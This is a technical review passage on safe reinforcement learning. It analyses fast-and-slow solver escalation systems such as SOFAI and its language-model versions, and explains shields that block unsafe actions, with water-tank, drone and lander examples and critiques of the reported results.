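The module computes the reflection term in a separate step between trajectories. It replays a share of recent trajectories using only the slow solver and scores both versions by multiplying reward by length. It then divides the sum of the differences by the sum of their absolute values, which gives a number between −1 and 1. The term is positive when the slow solver would have done better, and a positive term makes escalation more likely.

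A small change to the example shows how weak the protection is. If only 20 milliseconds remained, the cost would be 1.5, and the module would accept the fast solver's move however low its trust in that solver. A backup controller would instead take over when time ran out.

Setting risk aversion to its maximum doesn't guarantee a call to the slow solver either. Trust cannot exceed 1, so every move fails the first test when risk aversion is 1. But the module still accepts the fast solver's move if time is short or if it estimates no gain from the slow solver. Risk aversion also affects the last step, because a higher setting magnifies the penalties in the expected rewards.

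If expected rewards are in the same units as the grid's penalties, the last step also gives computing time surprisingly little weight until it runs out. After the time check, the cost term is at most 1, and the reflection term raises or lowers the required gain by at most 1. The required gain is therefore never more than 2 points, half the penalty for a single move.

Some of the printed formulas also don't match their descriptions. The factor of 0.95 is meant to leave a margin, so that a trajectory slightly worse than average doesn't trigger a closer look. But every unfinished trajectory has a negative reward. If the average is −40, the threshold is 0.95 × −40 = −38, so even an average trajectory fails the test. Under this formula, lowering the factor to 0.5 would trigger the closer look more often, but in the experiments it reduced the use of the slow solver.

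The program therefore probably uses a different comparison. The 2022 version divided the current reward by the average and continued if the ratio was low, but when both are negative, a low ratio means the trajectory is doing better than average. Similarly, the sign in the printed formula for the reflection term is the reverse of the one in the text.

### Fewer violations at higher risk aversion

Using the fast solver that makes 25% of its moves at random, Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues compared the two extremes of risk aversion.

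| | Risk aversion 0 | Risk aversion 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per trajectory (standard deviation) | 1.75 (3.25) | 0.94 (2.17) |
| Mean reward | −201 | −121 |
| Share of moves from the slow solver | 22% | 34% |

Violations fell by 47% but still averaged close to one per trajectory. The number varied widely between trajectories, with standard deviations about twice the averages. If all 5,000 trajectories were independent, each average would have a standard error below 0.05, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for the gap of 0.8 between the averages. But trajectories on the same grid aren't independent, and ten grids are a small sample of possible layouts.

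### Does the combination beat both solvers?

The researchers conclude that SOFAI performs better than either solver alone on almost all of their criteria. A second set of experiments, with three or four constrained directions, provides a test of this claim. The table gives averages per trajectory, with standard deviations in brackets for violations. "Combined" is SOFAI with a tolerance factor of 0.95 and no reflection step.

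| Constrained directions | Solver | Violations | Reward | Moves | Time | Share of moves from slow solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Slow | 0.38 (0.89) | −40 | 7.1 | 63 ms | 100% |
| 3 | Fast, 25% random | 3.77 (8.07) | −424 | 17.3 | 1.7 ms | 0% |
| 3 | Combined, 25% random | 0.66 (1.11) | −104 | 11.4 | 27 ms | 25% |
| 3 | Fast, no random moves | 7.05 (14.96) | −833 | 38.9 | 11 ms | 0% |
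| 3 | Combined, no random moves | 0.09 (0.34) | −38 | 8.8 | 12 ms | 15% |
| 4 | Slow | 2.62 (7.40) | −158 | 10.4 | 101 ms | 100% |
| 4 | Fast, 25% random | 4.69 (9.72) | −503 | 16.4 | 1.6 ms | 0% |
| 4 | Combined, 25% random | 1.72 (4.33) | −211 | 13.4 | 28 ms | 21% |
| 4 | Fast, no random moves | 11.21 (20.24) | −1,234 | 44.8 | 13 ms | 0% |
| 4 | Combined, no random moves | 0.40 (2.35) | −216 | 44.3 | 34 ms | 11% |

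With three constrained directions and 25% random moves, the combination removes most of the fast solver's violations and takes less than half the slow solver's time. However, it has more violations and a lower reward than the slow solver.

Without random moves, SOFAI has fewer violations than either solver. A fast solver that always repeats its best-known move can get stuck in a loop, which the slow solver can break. SOFAI also records the slow solver's moves so the fast solver can reuse the good ones later. In most versions, the slow solver makes a smaller share of the moves as this record grows. With four constrained directions, however, SOFAI kept violations low but its trajectories took 44 moves, four times as many as the slow solver's.

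The ranking by reward reversed between the two sets of runs. In the main experiment, which also used four constrained directions, the combination with 25% random moves earned −121 and the slow solver earned −208. In the second set, the combination earned −211 and the slow solver earned −158. The researchers ran the two sets on different computers, which matters for a system that takes time into account, and a few difficult layouts among ten random grids can also decide the result.

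The reported violation counts may be wrong. Because the penalties are fixed, the average reward must equal −4 times the average number of moves, minus 50 times the average number of violations, plus at most 10 for reaching the goal. For the slow solver with three constrained directions, this gives a reward between −47 and −37, which fits the reported −40. For the combination with 25% random moves, it gives between −79 and −69, but the reported reward is −104. For the fast solver, it gives between −258 and −248, but the reported reward is −424.

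These gaps would close if the fast solver and the combination had about twice as many violations as the table shows. With four constrained directions and 25% random moves, the combination would then have more than 3 violations per trajectory, compared with the slow solver's 2.62. It would still have an advantage without random moves. The relative effect of risk aversion would also remain, since both averages being compared come from the combination.

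The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the researchers make. SOFAI is reliably faster than the slow solver and earns far more reward than the fast one. Whether it also makes better decisions than the slow solver depends on the grids and the version of the fast solver.

The reflection step also has mixed effects, although the study reports that it improves every measure. With three constrained directions and 25% random moves, it reduced violations from 0.66 to 0.61 but increased the time from 27 to 37 milliseconds. Without random moves, it increased violations from 0.09 to 0.11.

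None of these systems comes close to enforcing a hard constraint. The study doesn't report violation rates, but they can't be higher than the mean number of violations or lower than mean² / (mean² + SD²), where SD is the standard deviation. This puts the violation rate for the slow solver with three constrained directions between about 15% and 38%.

Some of those violations may be unavoidable. If two of a cell's eight neighbours are constrained, a random slip leads into one of them on 2.5% of moves. At that rate, 16% of seven-move trajectories would include at least one violation.

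### Low trust as a warning sign

Escalation works only if trust in the fast solver is low when it is about to make a mistake. SOFAI keeps a single record of past violations for the whole grid. Suppose a fast solver makes 90% of its moves in open areas, where it never breaks a constraint, and 10% beside forbidden cells, where half its moves break one. Overall, 95% of its moves are free of violations. With risk aversion at 0.9, that record doesn't trigger the slower solver even beside a forbidden cell, so only low confidence or a poor reward so far can do so.

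A model's confidence can similarly fail to show which of its answers are wrong. *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) tested small, fast decision models on 600 questions about what to do next in the video game Doom, using a rule-based program to supply the correct answers. The best model had a 0.89 probability of being more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. When both answers were to the same kind of question, the probability fell to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. The overall figure was higher because the model was confident about fights and doors, which it handled well, and unsure about exits and items to collect, which it handled badly.

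Such a signal can still be useful. Sending the least confident 30% of decisions to a slower reasoning model raised accuracy by 13 percentage points more than sending a random 30%, or by 8 points more when the answer options were in random order. But this confidence signal mainly identifies situations where the fast model is weak. A rare mistake in a situation the model usually handles well would probably not be sent to the slower model, and even one such mistake can violate a hard constraint.

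The benefit also shrank in real-time play, where the game continued while the slower model ran, which could take 12 seconds. No version reached the exit in 33 games.

SOFAI uses hand-chosen thresholds, whereas Labiosa and Hanna trained their switching component by reinforcement learning. Its inputs are the uncertainty score, the distance to the goal and its own previous choice, each recorded over the last four decisions. In a box-pushing puzzle where a wrong push can make the goal unreachable, their system scored −24, compared with −133 for always using the policy and −45 for the best fixed planning depth.

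The result in this puzzle fell to −74 without the uncertainty score and to −111 without the history of earlier decisions. Recent progress was thus at least as informative as uncertainty, which supports SOFAI's use of both the reward so far and trust in the fast solver. However, the results show only that learned switching saves time. The tasks had no hard constraints, and the planner had a perfect model of the environment.

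### Language models as the fast solver

Later versions of SOFAI replace the fast solver with a language model and apply the design to problems whose answers a program can check. One such problem is graph colouring, in which each node of a network must get one of a fixed number of colours and no two connected nodes may share a colour. A program can check a proposed colouring in one pass over the connections, but finding a valid one can take a very long search.

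*A Neurosymbolic Fast and Slow Architecture for Graph Coloring* (Khandelwal, Pallagani and colleagues, 2024) describes SOFAI-v2. Its fast solver is Mistral-7B, a small language model. Its slow solver is DSATUR, a search algorithm that colours the most restricted nodes first and backtracks when it gets stuck. The module that chooses between them checks each proposed colouring, lists any conflicts and lets the language model try again. It calls DSATUR if several rounds produce no solution, and no longer relies on confidence.

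The paper reports a success rate 10.5% higher than DSATUR's and solving times up to 30% shorter. Separating solvable from unsolvable graphs gives a less impressive picture. These are the success rates within 200 seconds for graphs in which each pair of nodes had a 50% chance of a connection:

| Graphs | Language model alone | DSATUR alone | SOFAI-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nodes, solvable | 0% | 100% | 100% |
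| 20 nodes, solvable | 0% | 5% | 7% |
| 50 nodes, solvable | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 nodes, unsolvable | 46% | 4% | 76% |
| 50 nodes, unsolvable | 4% | 0% | 54% |

Nearly all the gains come from unsolvable graphs, where the correct answer is "not solvable". SOFAI-v2 checks colourings strictly, but it accepts "not solvable" from the language model without proof, so it doesn't catch false claims that no colouring exists. A program that always answered "not solvable" would score 100% on the unsolvable graphs and zero on the others. The scoring also counted a problem as solved if any of three runs succeeded.

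SOFAI-LM, the next version, uses a reasoning model as the slow solver. In *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025) paired 8-billion-parameter versions of the language model Granite 3.3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The language model got up to 15 attempts, with feedback after each failure.

| Task | Reasoning model alone | SOFAI-LM |
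|---|---|---|
| Solvable graphs with 25 nodes | 2% | 42% |
| Debugging Python code | 37% | 70% |
| Debugging C++ code | 40% | 73% |

SOFAI-LM also took less time on average in all three tasks. But the reasoning model solves only 2% of the graph problems by itself, so it can't have contributed much to that result. Most of the improvement must come from repeated attempts with an exact checker, which the reasoning model didn't have when run alone. In the debugging tasks, the feedback came from the same tests that determined success. Both models are small and old by current standards, so the comparison is weak evidence about today's reasoning models.

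When SOFAI-LM escalates to the slower solver, it can pass along the language model's failed attempts. This helped with debugging, where most of the code is already correct and the repair is local, but hurt performance on graph colouring, where one wrong colour may require changes across the whole graph.

The roles can also be reversed, with a language model as the slow component. Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues (2026), in *When in Doubt, Plan It Out*, combined a PPO policy with a 2-billion-parameter language model on FrozenLake, a grid of ice with holes. Their system, PACT, runs the policy network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs differ. If they differ too much, PACT waits for the language model to produce a plan. Before PACT uses the plan, a simulation checks that it is feasible, avoids the holes and reaches the goal.

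On a slippery six-by-six grid, PACT earned an average reward of 0.93, compared with 0.64 for the policy alone and 0.47 for the language model alone. SayCan, an earlier method that consults a language model one step at a time, earned 0.53, though it used the language model for about the same share of actions as PACT. Checking and following a whole plan seems to matter more than how often the system consults the language model. But the check relies on a hand-written, approximate model of the environment, and a slip can still take the navigator off a plan that passed. If the language model takes too long, PACT returns control to the uncertain policy.

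*Dual Process Motion Planning* (Yan, Fabiano and Abate, 2026) applies the SOFAI design to simulated motion planning and calls a slower solver when a simulated run of the fast policy hits an obstacle or misses the goal. The paper tests two slow solvers, a trajectory optimiser that needs a lot of computation and a controller that needs less and corrects one step at a time. The fast policy alone succeeded in 36.4% of tests and took 0.23 seconds on average.

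| Slow solver | Success alone | Success combined | Time alone | Time combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory optimiser | 84.8% | 85.1% | 5.7 s | 5.0 s |
| Step-by-step controller | 82.0% | 84.1% | 0.66 s | 0.98 s |

The combination saved time only with the slower of the two solvers. With the other, trying the fast policy first added more time than it saved. With either one, if the solver finds no satisfactory solution within the time limit, the system returns the fast policy's best proposal, even though that proposal has already failed the safety check.

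## A water tank and a delivery drone: shields that block every unsafe action

Several of the escalation systems accept a doubtful action when time runs out. A shield with an absolute guarantee, by contrast, allows an action only if, according to an environment model, the system can still avoid every violation afterwards, whatever the environment does.

Alshiekh and colleagues, who were among the first to use shields in reinforcement learning, explain the method with a hot-water tank. A policy opens and closes the inlet valve and should use as little energy as possible. It has to learn by trial and error how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. Three rules apply from the start:

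- The tank must never run empty.
- It must never overflow its capacity of 100 litres.
- Whenever the valve opens or closes, it must keep the new setting for at least three seconds, which limits wear.

The researchers write these rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The part of the valve rule that covers closing is G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close), where G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". If the valve is open now and closed one second later, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that.

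The shield also needs a rough model of the tank. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, a closed valve lets in nothing, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. In one second, the level therefore rises by 0 to 2 litres if the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 litre if it is closed.

### Why the valve may not open above 93 litres

Suppose the tank holds 93 litres when the valve opens. The valve has to stay open for three seconds, and in the worst case 2 litres flow in every second and none flow out. The level then reaches 93 + 3 × 2 = 99 litres, just below the limit. Starting from 94 litres, it could reach 100. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, even though a tank with 94 litres would only reach 96 after the first second.

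At low levels, closing the valve is dangerous because it has to stay closed for three seconds, and up to 1 litre flows out each second. Closing at 4 litres leaves at least 1 litre when the valve can open again. Once it opens, the level cannot fall, because at least as much water flows in as out. Closing at 3 litres could leave the tank empty, so the shield keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4 litres.

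Alshiekh and colleagues give the thresholds of 93 and 4. The same arithmetic, in whole litres, gives the full set of choices for a valve that has already kept its setting for three seconds:

| Level (litres) | If the valve is closed | If the valve is open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Must open | Must stay open |
| 2–3 | Free choice | Must stay open |
| 4–93 | Free choice | Free choice |
| 94–97 | Must stay closed | Free choice |
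| 98–99 | Must stay closed | Must close |

Over most of the range, the shield has no effect, and the policy can look for the levels that use the least energy.

### The tank as a game

An engineer can work out the tank's thresholds by hand, but larger systems need a program. The program treats the problem as a game between the controller and the environment. In each round, the environment picks any outcome the model allows, such as how much water flows in, and the controller picks an action. The controller loses if the game reaches a state that breaks a rule.

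Each state of the game combines the water level with whatever the rules require the program to remember. For the valve rule, the program must remember whether the valve is open or closed, and whether it has been that way for one second, two seconds, or at least three. That gives six possibilities, which, with 100 water levels from 0 to 99 litres, make 600 states. Two extra states, one for a broken rule and one for behaviour that the model excludes, bring the total to 602. The game leaves out the heater's energy use because no rule depends on it.

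The program then works backwards from the violations. It first marks every state that breaks a rule, then every state from which the environment can force the game into a marked state whatever the controller does. It repeats the second step until it finds no more states to mark. The unmarked states are the recoverable states of the game, called the winning region, and the shield allows exactly those actions that are certain to keep the game in this region.

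When water in the tank game is counted in whole litres, the backward steps mark only nine states that don't already break a rule. The tank is lost if the valve has been closed for one second at 1 or 2 litres, or for two seconds at 1 litre. It is also lost if the valve has been open for one second at 96 to 99 litres, or for two seconds at 98 or 99.

Koenighofer and colleagues demonstrate the procedure with a drone that flies over a city grid in the wind. In a smaller version of their example, the drone can fly one cell north or east, but the wind may carry it one cell north-east instead. Flying north from cell 2A can therefore end in 2B or 3B, and flying east can end in 3A or 3B. The only obstacle is a wall that fills column 5 in rows A to C.

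| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **D** | | | | | |
| **C** | | | | | wall |
| **B** | | | | round 1 | wall |
| **A** | | | round 2 | round 1 | wall |

In the first round, the program marks 4A and 4B. From 4B, for example, flying north could end in 5C, and flying east hits the wall with or without wind. It doesn't mark 4C, because flying north from there ends in 4D or 5D, which are both free. In the second round, it marks 3A, where flying north could end in 4B and flying east ends in 4A or 4B. In the third round, it marks nothing new, since a drone in 2A can safely fly north.

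The shield blocks flying east from 2A, three cells from the wall, because that move could end in 3A. If the wind dropped, a drone in 3A might still escape by flying north to 3B and continuing from there, but a shield with an absolute guarantee cannot rely on that.

### Two proofs and their assumptions

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of their shields. The first is correctness, which means that the system never breaks a rule and the shield always leaves at least one action available. The proof uses the same step-by-step argument as for recoverable states. It makes no assumption about how good the policy is, so with a shield, even a policy that acts at random, as many do early in training, would never empty the tank.

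The two conditions are also the same. The system must start in the winning region, and the model must be complete, meaning that it includes all behaviour that occurs. It may also include behaviour that never occurs.

The second property is minimum interference. The shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far, that action creates a chance of a later violation that no policy could remove. Any other shield that works in all such environments would have to block the action too.

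However, the shield's interference is minimal only relative to the model. The tank model works in whole litres and treats anything below 1 litre as empty, so the shield blocks closing the valve at 3.5 litres, even though the real tank would keep at least half a litre. A coarser model makes the shield less permissive, although the proof of minimum interference still holds. The proof also doesn't take into account how likely a violation is, so the shield blocks an action whether the gust that would make it unsafe is very rare or common.

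The shield can fail if its model leaves something out. For example, if the inflow can reach 2.5 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 100.5. After the first observation that contradicts the model, the shield as defined in the paper allows every action. This is because the shield only has to work where the model holds, so the game is defined so that the controller wins on any behaviour outside the model. A real system needs a fallback for this case. Koenighofer and colleagues suggest a predefined action, such as braking or landing, whenever a system is outside the winning region.

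### Before or after the policy

An engineer can put the shield before or after the policy. A shield placed before the policy gives it a list of safe actions, and the policy picks one. A shield placed after the policy checks the action the policy picked and replaces it if it is unsafe.

The policy can still choose the best safe action from the list. But the learning algorithm has to accept such a list as an input, as versions of PPO and deep Q-learning do.

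A shield placed after the policy works with any algorithm, even when the policy is finished and nobody can retrain it. However, the action it substitutes for an unsafe one may be safe but poor. Alshiekh and colleagues address this by letting the policy rank several actions, so that the shield can take the first safe one. If a drone's policy ranks north first, east second and west third, and flying north is unsafe but flying east is safe, the shield sends the drone east.

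For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues distinguish replacement from projection, which picks the safe action closest to the policy's choice. If a policy asks for a steering angle of 12 degrees and only angles up to 8 degrees are safe, projection gives 8 degrees, whereas replacement could give any safe angle, including 0 degrees.

### Which action should receive the reward?

When a shield replaces an action during training, the reward has to be credited to the right action. Suppose the policy tries to open the valve at 95 litres, the shield keeps it closed, and the heater's energy use brings a reward of −2. That reward results from keeping the valve closed, so it gives no information about opening it. Koenighofer and colleagues therefore recommend crediting the reward to the action the system executed, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the same advice.

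The learner can also record something for the action that the shield rejected. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two options:

- **A penalty.** The policy learns that opening the valve at 95 litres is bad, without the tank ever overflowing. But nothing guarantees that it learns this in every state.
- **The same reward as the executed action.** Opening the valve and keeping it closed then look equally good at 95 litres, because both have the same effect while the shield is on. The trained policy may propose either.

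Penalizing the policy for rejected actions can reduce performance, even though it seems more cautious. In one grid experiment, the policy that ranked three actions and received no penalty for rejected ones found the best path, while versions that received penalties or proposed a single action settled on worse paths.

With either option, the shield has to stay on after training. This is true even with a list of safe actions, because a policy that could never choose an unsafe action during training hasn't learned what such an action leads to.

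*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this dependence in a two-player version of Snake by running policies trained with and without a shield for 1,000 games each with the shield off. The policy trained without a shield did better than all the others, including those that had received a reward of −100 for every blocked action. The paper suggests that these penalties may have misled the policies because they applied to actions that could lead to a crash later, not to actions that immediately cause one.

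*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) similarly warns that a policy will be too dependent on its shield if the shield is suddenly removed. The paper proposes applying the shield with a probability that decreases over time, so that the policy experiences the consequences of some unsafe actions while it can still learn from them. This only makes sense if those consequences are merely unfortunate, so it can't replace a shield that enforces a hard constraint.

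Adding a shield only after training can also reduce performance. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), policies trained under a shield learned near-optimal behaviour within its limits. Policies shielded only afterwards might have learned a strategy that conflicted with the shield, so each intervention could do more harm. For a hard constraint, it is therefore usually best to train with the shield and keep it on afterwards.

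### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on five small tasks, mostly comparing learning with and without a shield.

| Task | Rules | Time to compute the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid with four bombs | No crashes, and at most two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | No violations, faster learning |
| 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | No crashes | 0.6 s | No violations, faster learning |
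| Car driving around a block | No crashes into walls | 2 s | No crashes, faster learning |
| Seaquest, a submarine video game | Surface before oxygen runs out, but not without divers while oxygen is plentiful | Not given | No violations, same performance |
| Water tank | The three rules above | Under 1 s | Best policy found much sooner |

The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. On the 9×9 grid, the researchers also tried a large penalty for unsafe actions instead of a shield, and that policy never reached the highest reward. In the 2018 version of the paper, they added a Pac-Man-like maze of 18×5 cells. They computed its shield in less than seven seconds, and the shielded player cleared the maze from the first game on.

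The car example shows that a shield can work with very little information. The shield's only inputs are which sides of the car are within 60 pixels of a wall. The car moves 3 pixels and can turn by up to 7.5 degrees per step, so its turning radius is about 23 pixels. A warning at 60 pixels therefore leaves plenty of room to turn away, and the shield doesn't need the car's exact position.

The shielded runs had no violations, which is good evidence that the method works as designed. The results are weaker evidence that it is useful in the real world. The grid worlds came with exact models, which few real systems have. In Seaquest, the policy learned from screen images, but the shield read the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the simulator, so the experiment did not test a shield that also has to interpret images.

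### A delivery drone and a hostile neighbour

In a more demanding demonstration by Koenighofer and colleagues, a policy steers a delivery drone across a grid of buildings that it shares with a second drone. The shield's model assumes that the second drone is trying to cause a collision. If the shield can prevent collisions with a hostile drone, it can prevent them with any other drone that moves by the same rules.

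The policy received a reward for reaching its destination, a penalty for each violation and a small penalty for each step. The researchers trained it with PPO for about 120,000 steps, either without a shield or with one that listed the safe actions. They averaged the results over five runs.

| | Without a shield | With a shield |
|---|---|---|
| Violations during training | Many, on a chart whose scale runs to 1,500 | None |
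| Final reward | Similar | Similar |
| Learning speed | Slow | Reached its final reward in a fraction of the time |

The shield handled the hard part of the task, avoiding the second drone, so the policy only had to learn the route. The unshielded policy eventually learned to avoid collisions too, so the shield's lasting benefit here was the guarantee of safety rather than a higher reward.

Assuming the worst can also rule out useful behaviour. Suppose the shortest route runs through an alley one cell wide. A hostile drone could trap the delivery drone there, so the shield would stop it from entering, even if the other drone always gave way in practice. If a hostile drone could force a collision from the starting position, no action would be safe, so there would be no shield to compute. Koenighofer and colleagues advise lowering the safety requirement in such cases, for example by accepting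 a small risk.

Shields can also slow learning. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that visiting unsafe states can help a policy learn its task and generalise, and that a restrictive shield may keep it from exploring enough to find the best behaviour.

### Building a correct model

Most practical difficulties come from the world model. In a 2026 lecture, *Safe Autonomous Agents via Shielding*, Könighofer, the first author of the drone study, calls an accurate world model the central assumption of shielding and points to recent progress in learning such models from data.

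Engineers can allow for uncertainty by assuming a wider range of behaviour. If the tank's inflow might reach 3 litres per second, three seconds could add 9 litres, so the shield would block opening the valve above 90 litres instead of 93. The tank stays safe but loses a little of its usable range. This works only for errors that the engineer has thought of and can bound.

Errors in perception can cause the shield to allow an unsafe action. If the gauge reads 2 litres too low, a reading of 93 means the tank holds 95, and opening the valve could bring it to 101. Lowering the threshold to 91 would allow for that error. It is much harder to allow for a camera system that mistakes a drone for a bird, because there is no small, known margin between the two. Koenighofer and colleagues note that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

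When the system can observe only part of its state, engineers can sometimes build a shield that allows an action only if it is safe in every state consistent with the observations. Computing a good policy for such problems can be extremely hard, and in some cases no algorithm can do it.

The number of states is another obstacle. The backward computation takes time proportional to the size of the game, which grows quickly as drones are added. Two drones on a 10×10 grid have 100 × 100 = 10,000 combinations of positions, three have a million, and five have ten billion. Leaving out features that don't affect safety, such as the temperature or the delivery address, makes the model smaller. Koenighofer and colleagues say the best methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

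A grid of states is also poorly suited to robots whose positions and movements vary continuously. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) develop shields that work directly with continuous states and actions.

Until recently, software was a further barrier. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) present TempestPy, a library that connects a program for computing shields to the standard tools for reinforcement learning. They also present MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid worlds with slippery floors and hostile characters. Using the two together takes three steps:

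1. MiniGridSafe writes the environment model automatically.
2. TempestPy calculates the risk of every action in every state, once, before training.
3. A wrapper around the environment gives the policy a list of allowed actions at each step.

If no action meets the safety requirement, the wrapper allows only the least risky ones.

Pranger and Könighofer tried this on a grid where a patrolling adversary can catch the player. They assumed the worst about the adversary's movements and allowed no risk. Unlike in the two-drone demonstration, the policy needed the shield to learn the task. Over five runs, the shielded policy quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided the adversary. Without a shield, the policy never learned to avoid the adversary effectively, and the number of catches kept rising throughout training.

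The automatic model is correct by construction because the library generates it from the same description as the simulated world. A real robot has no such description, so its engineers still have to write the model and a function that translates sensor readings into the model's states. A mistake in either can invalidate the guarantee. TempestPy also lists every state individually, which limits it to small problems.

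A mistake in a large shield can be hard to spot. The tank's shield fits in a table of five rows, but Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the decisions of automatically computed shields are often as hard to interpret as those of the policies they restrict. One way to make a controller more readable is to represent it as a decision tree, which reaches a decision through a series of simple questions.

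### Rules about eventually arriving

Blocking unsafe actions is enough for rules of the form "this must never happen", because any violation occurs within a finite number of steps. It isn't enough for a rule such as "the drone must eventually arrive". However long the drone has waited, it could still arrive later, so it never breaks the rule at any particular step.

Adding a deadline can solve this. A drone breaks the rule "arrive within 30 minutes" at a definite time, so an ordinary shield can enforce it by blocking any action after which the drone might be late. But the guarantee again has to hold in the worst case, so no shield can enforce the deadline if a hostile drone can hover over the destination for half an hour.

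A shield can also block actions that make arrival impossible, such as draining the battery halfway there. The drone will then arrive eventually if the policy keeps trying every allowed action. If the policy might not do that, the shield has to steer the drone towards its destination at some point, and it isn't obvious when. Stepping in early may be unnecessary because the policy was about to steer the drone there anyway.

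*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) makes the strength of this push adjustable. Its shields, called STARs, change the probabilities with which a policy picks its actions. A program first computes three kinds of instructions from the rules: actions the system must never take, actions it must eventually stop taking, and groups of actions it must keep choosing from if it keeps returning to certain states.

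STARs set the probability of a forbidden action to zero. For the other two kinds of instruction, they keep a running count of what the system does. Each time the system takes an action that it should eventually give up, the shield lowers that action's probability. Each time the system passes a state without taking a required action, the shield raises the probability of that action. The size of each change is the enforcement parameter γ, which an operator can adjust while the system runs.

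Suppose a warehouse robot earns most of its reward in one area but must keep returning to a delivery point. At a junction, the policy turns towards the delivery point 10% of the time and stays in the rewarding area 90% of the time. After n visits without a delivery turn, the shield adds γn to the 0.1 and rescales the two numbers so that they sum to 1. The probability of the delivery turn becomes

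(0.1 + γn) / (1 + γn).

| Visits without a delivery turn | γ = 0.1 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 40% | 85% |
| 20 | 70% | 100% |

The last entry is 100% because STARs also remove any action whose probability falls to a chosen threshold, 5% in this example. The robot must therefore make the delivery turn after 17 missed visits with γ = 1, or after 170 with γ = 0.1. Once it does, the count of missed visits returns to zero.

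Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded policy satisfies the rules from any state in the winning region. They also prove that, with low enough settings, its behaviour over any fixed number of steps stays close to the original policy's, as long as that behaviour is compatible with the rules. Low settings therefore preserve reward but delay the required visits. In tests on 383 random grids, a higher γ led to more frequent visits and lower reward, and the trade-off was steeper when the required area was far from the rewarding one.

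The method also works on fairly large models. The researchers computed shields for a simulated kitchen in which two cooks prepare soups, using models with up to 2.2 million states. The computation took about an hour and had to run only once, before deployment.

In another test, they trained a policy to land a simulated lunar lander safely anywhere and then used a shield to steer it to a landing pad at a random position. They ran each version 200 times.

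| Version | Landed on the pad | Average steps to land on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Shield that only blocks leaving the area or landing off the pad | 31% | 8,082 |
| STARs | 87% | 4,650 |

Steering towards the pad clearly worked better than only blocking the alternatives, but the lander still missed the goal in 13% of runs. The proofs also don't apply to the simulated lander, because the shield's model was a 60×60 grid on which each action moves the lander exactly one cell. The simulation has eight continuous variables, and the lander carries its momentum from one step to the next.

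## Drones in wind: shields that allow a small risk

Koenighofer and colleagues examined the drawbacks of an absolute guarantee in a second drone experiment, in which wind can push a delivery drone into a building. Each grid cell has its own wind direction, and at each step the wind has a 5% chance of pushing the drone in that direction. The shields allow an action only if the drone can then keep its risk of a crash over the next 20 steps at or below a threshold ε. The researchers trained policies with ε set to 0, 0.03 and 0.05, and one policy without a shield.

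| Shield | Route learned | Reward | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shortest and narrowest, close to the buildings | Lower than with ε = 0.03 or 0.05 | Most |
| ε = 0.03 or 0.05 | Between the buildings, slightly further from the walls | Highest, and learned fastest | Fewer, and fewer still at 0.03 |
| ε = 0 | Longest, all the way around the building | Lower | Fewest |

The shields that allowed some risk blocked the most dangerous routes, so the policy had less to explore. They still allowed the drone to use the passage between the buildings, which the zero-risk shield blocked because of rare gusts.

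The 20-step horizon also matters because risk accumulates over a flight. If a 0.1% risk of crashing remained at every step, 63% of 1,000-step flights would end in a crash, so hardly any action would count as safe without a time limit. Koenighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the mission length or battery life.

### The lowest possible risk in each cell

To judge an action, the shield needs the probability of a violation if the drone behaves as safely as possible from then on. Let x(s, h) be the lowest achievable probability of a violation within h steps from state s. It is 1 if s is itself a violation, and 0 if s is not a violation and no steps remain. In all other cases,

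x(s, h) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′, h − 1),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. A program starts with h = 0 and works up to the full horizon, in time proportional to the number of states, actions and steps.

The small grid used earlier to explain absolute shields shows the difference. A wall fills column 5 in rows A to C, the drone flies north or east, and wind may carry it north-east instead. Suppose the wind does so 5% of the time. From 4B, the drone's best move is north, and it crashes only if the wind blows, so the lowest risk there is 5%. From 3A, flying north leads to 4B only if the wind blows, which gives a risk of 5% × 5% = 0.25%. The same calculation gives the risk of each move in row A:

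| Cell | Risk of flying north | Risk of flying east |
|---|---|---|
| 2A | 0% | 0.24% |
| 3A | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 4A | 9.75% | 100% |

The absolute shield blocks flying east from 2A because of that 0.24% risk. A shield with a 3% threshold allows the move but still blocks flying east from 3A. In 4A both moves exceed the threshold, so the shield needs a fallback rule, such as taking the safest move available.

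### Acceptable risks that add up

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, avoided the problem of cells like 4A by comparing each action with the safest alternative. Their shield blocks an action if

δ × (risk of the action) > (risk of the safest action),

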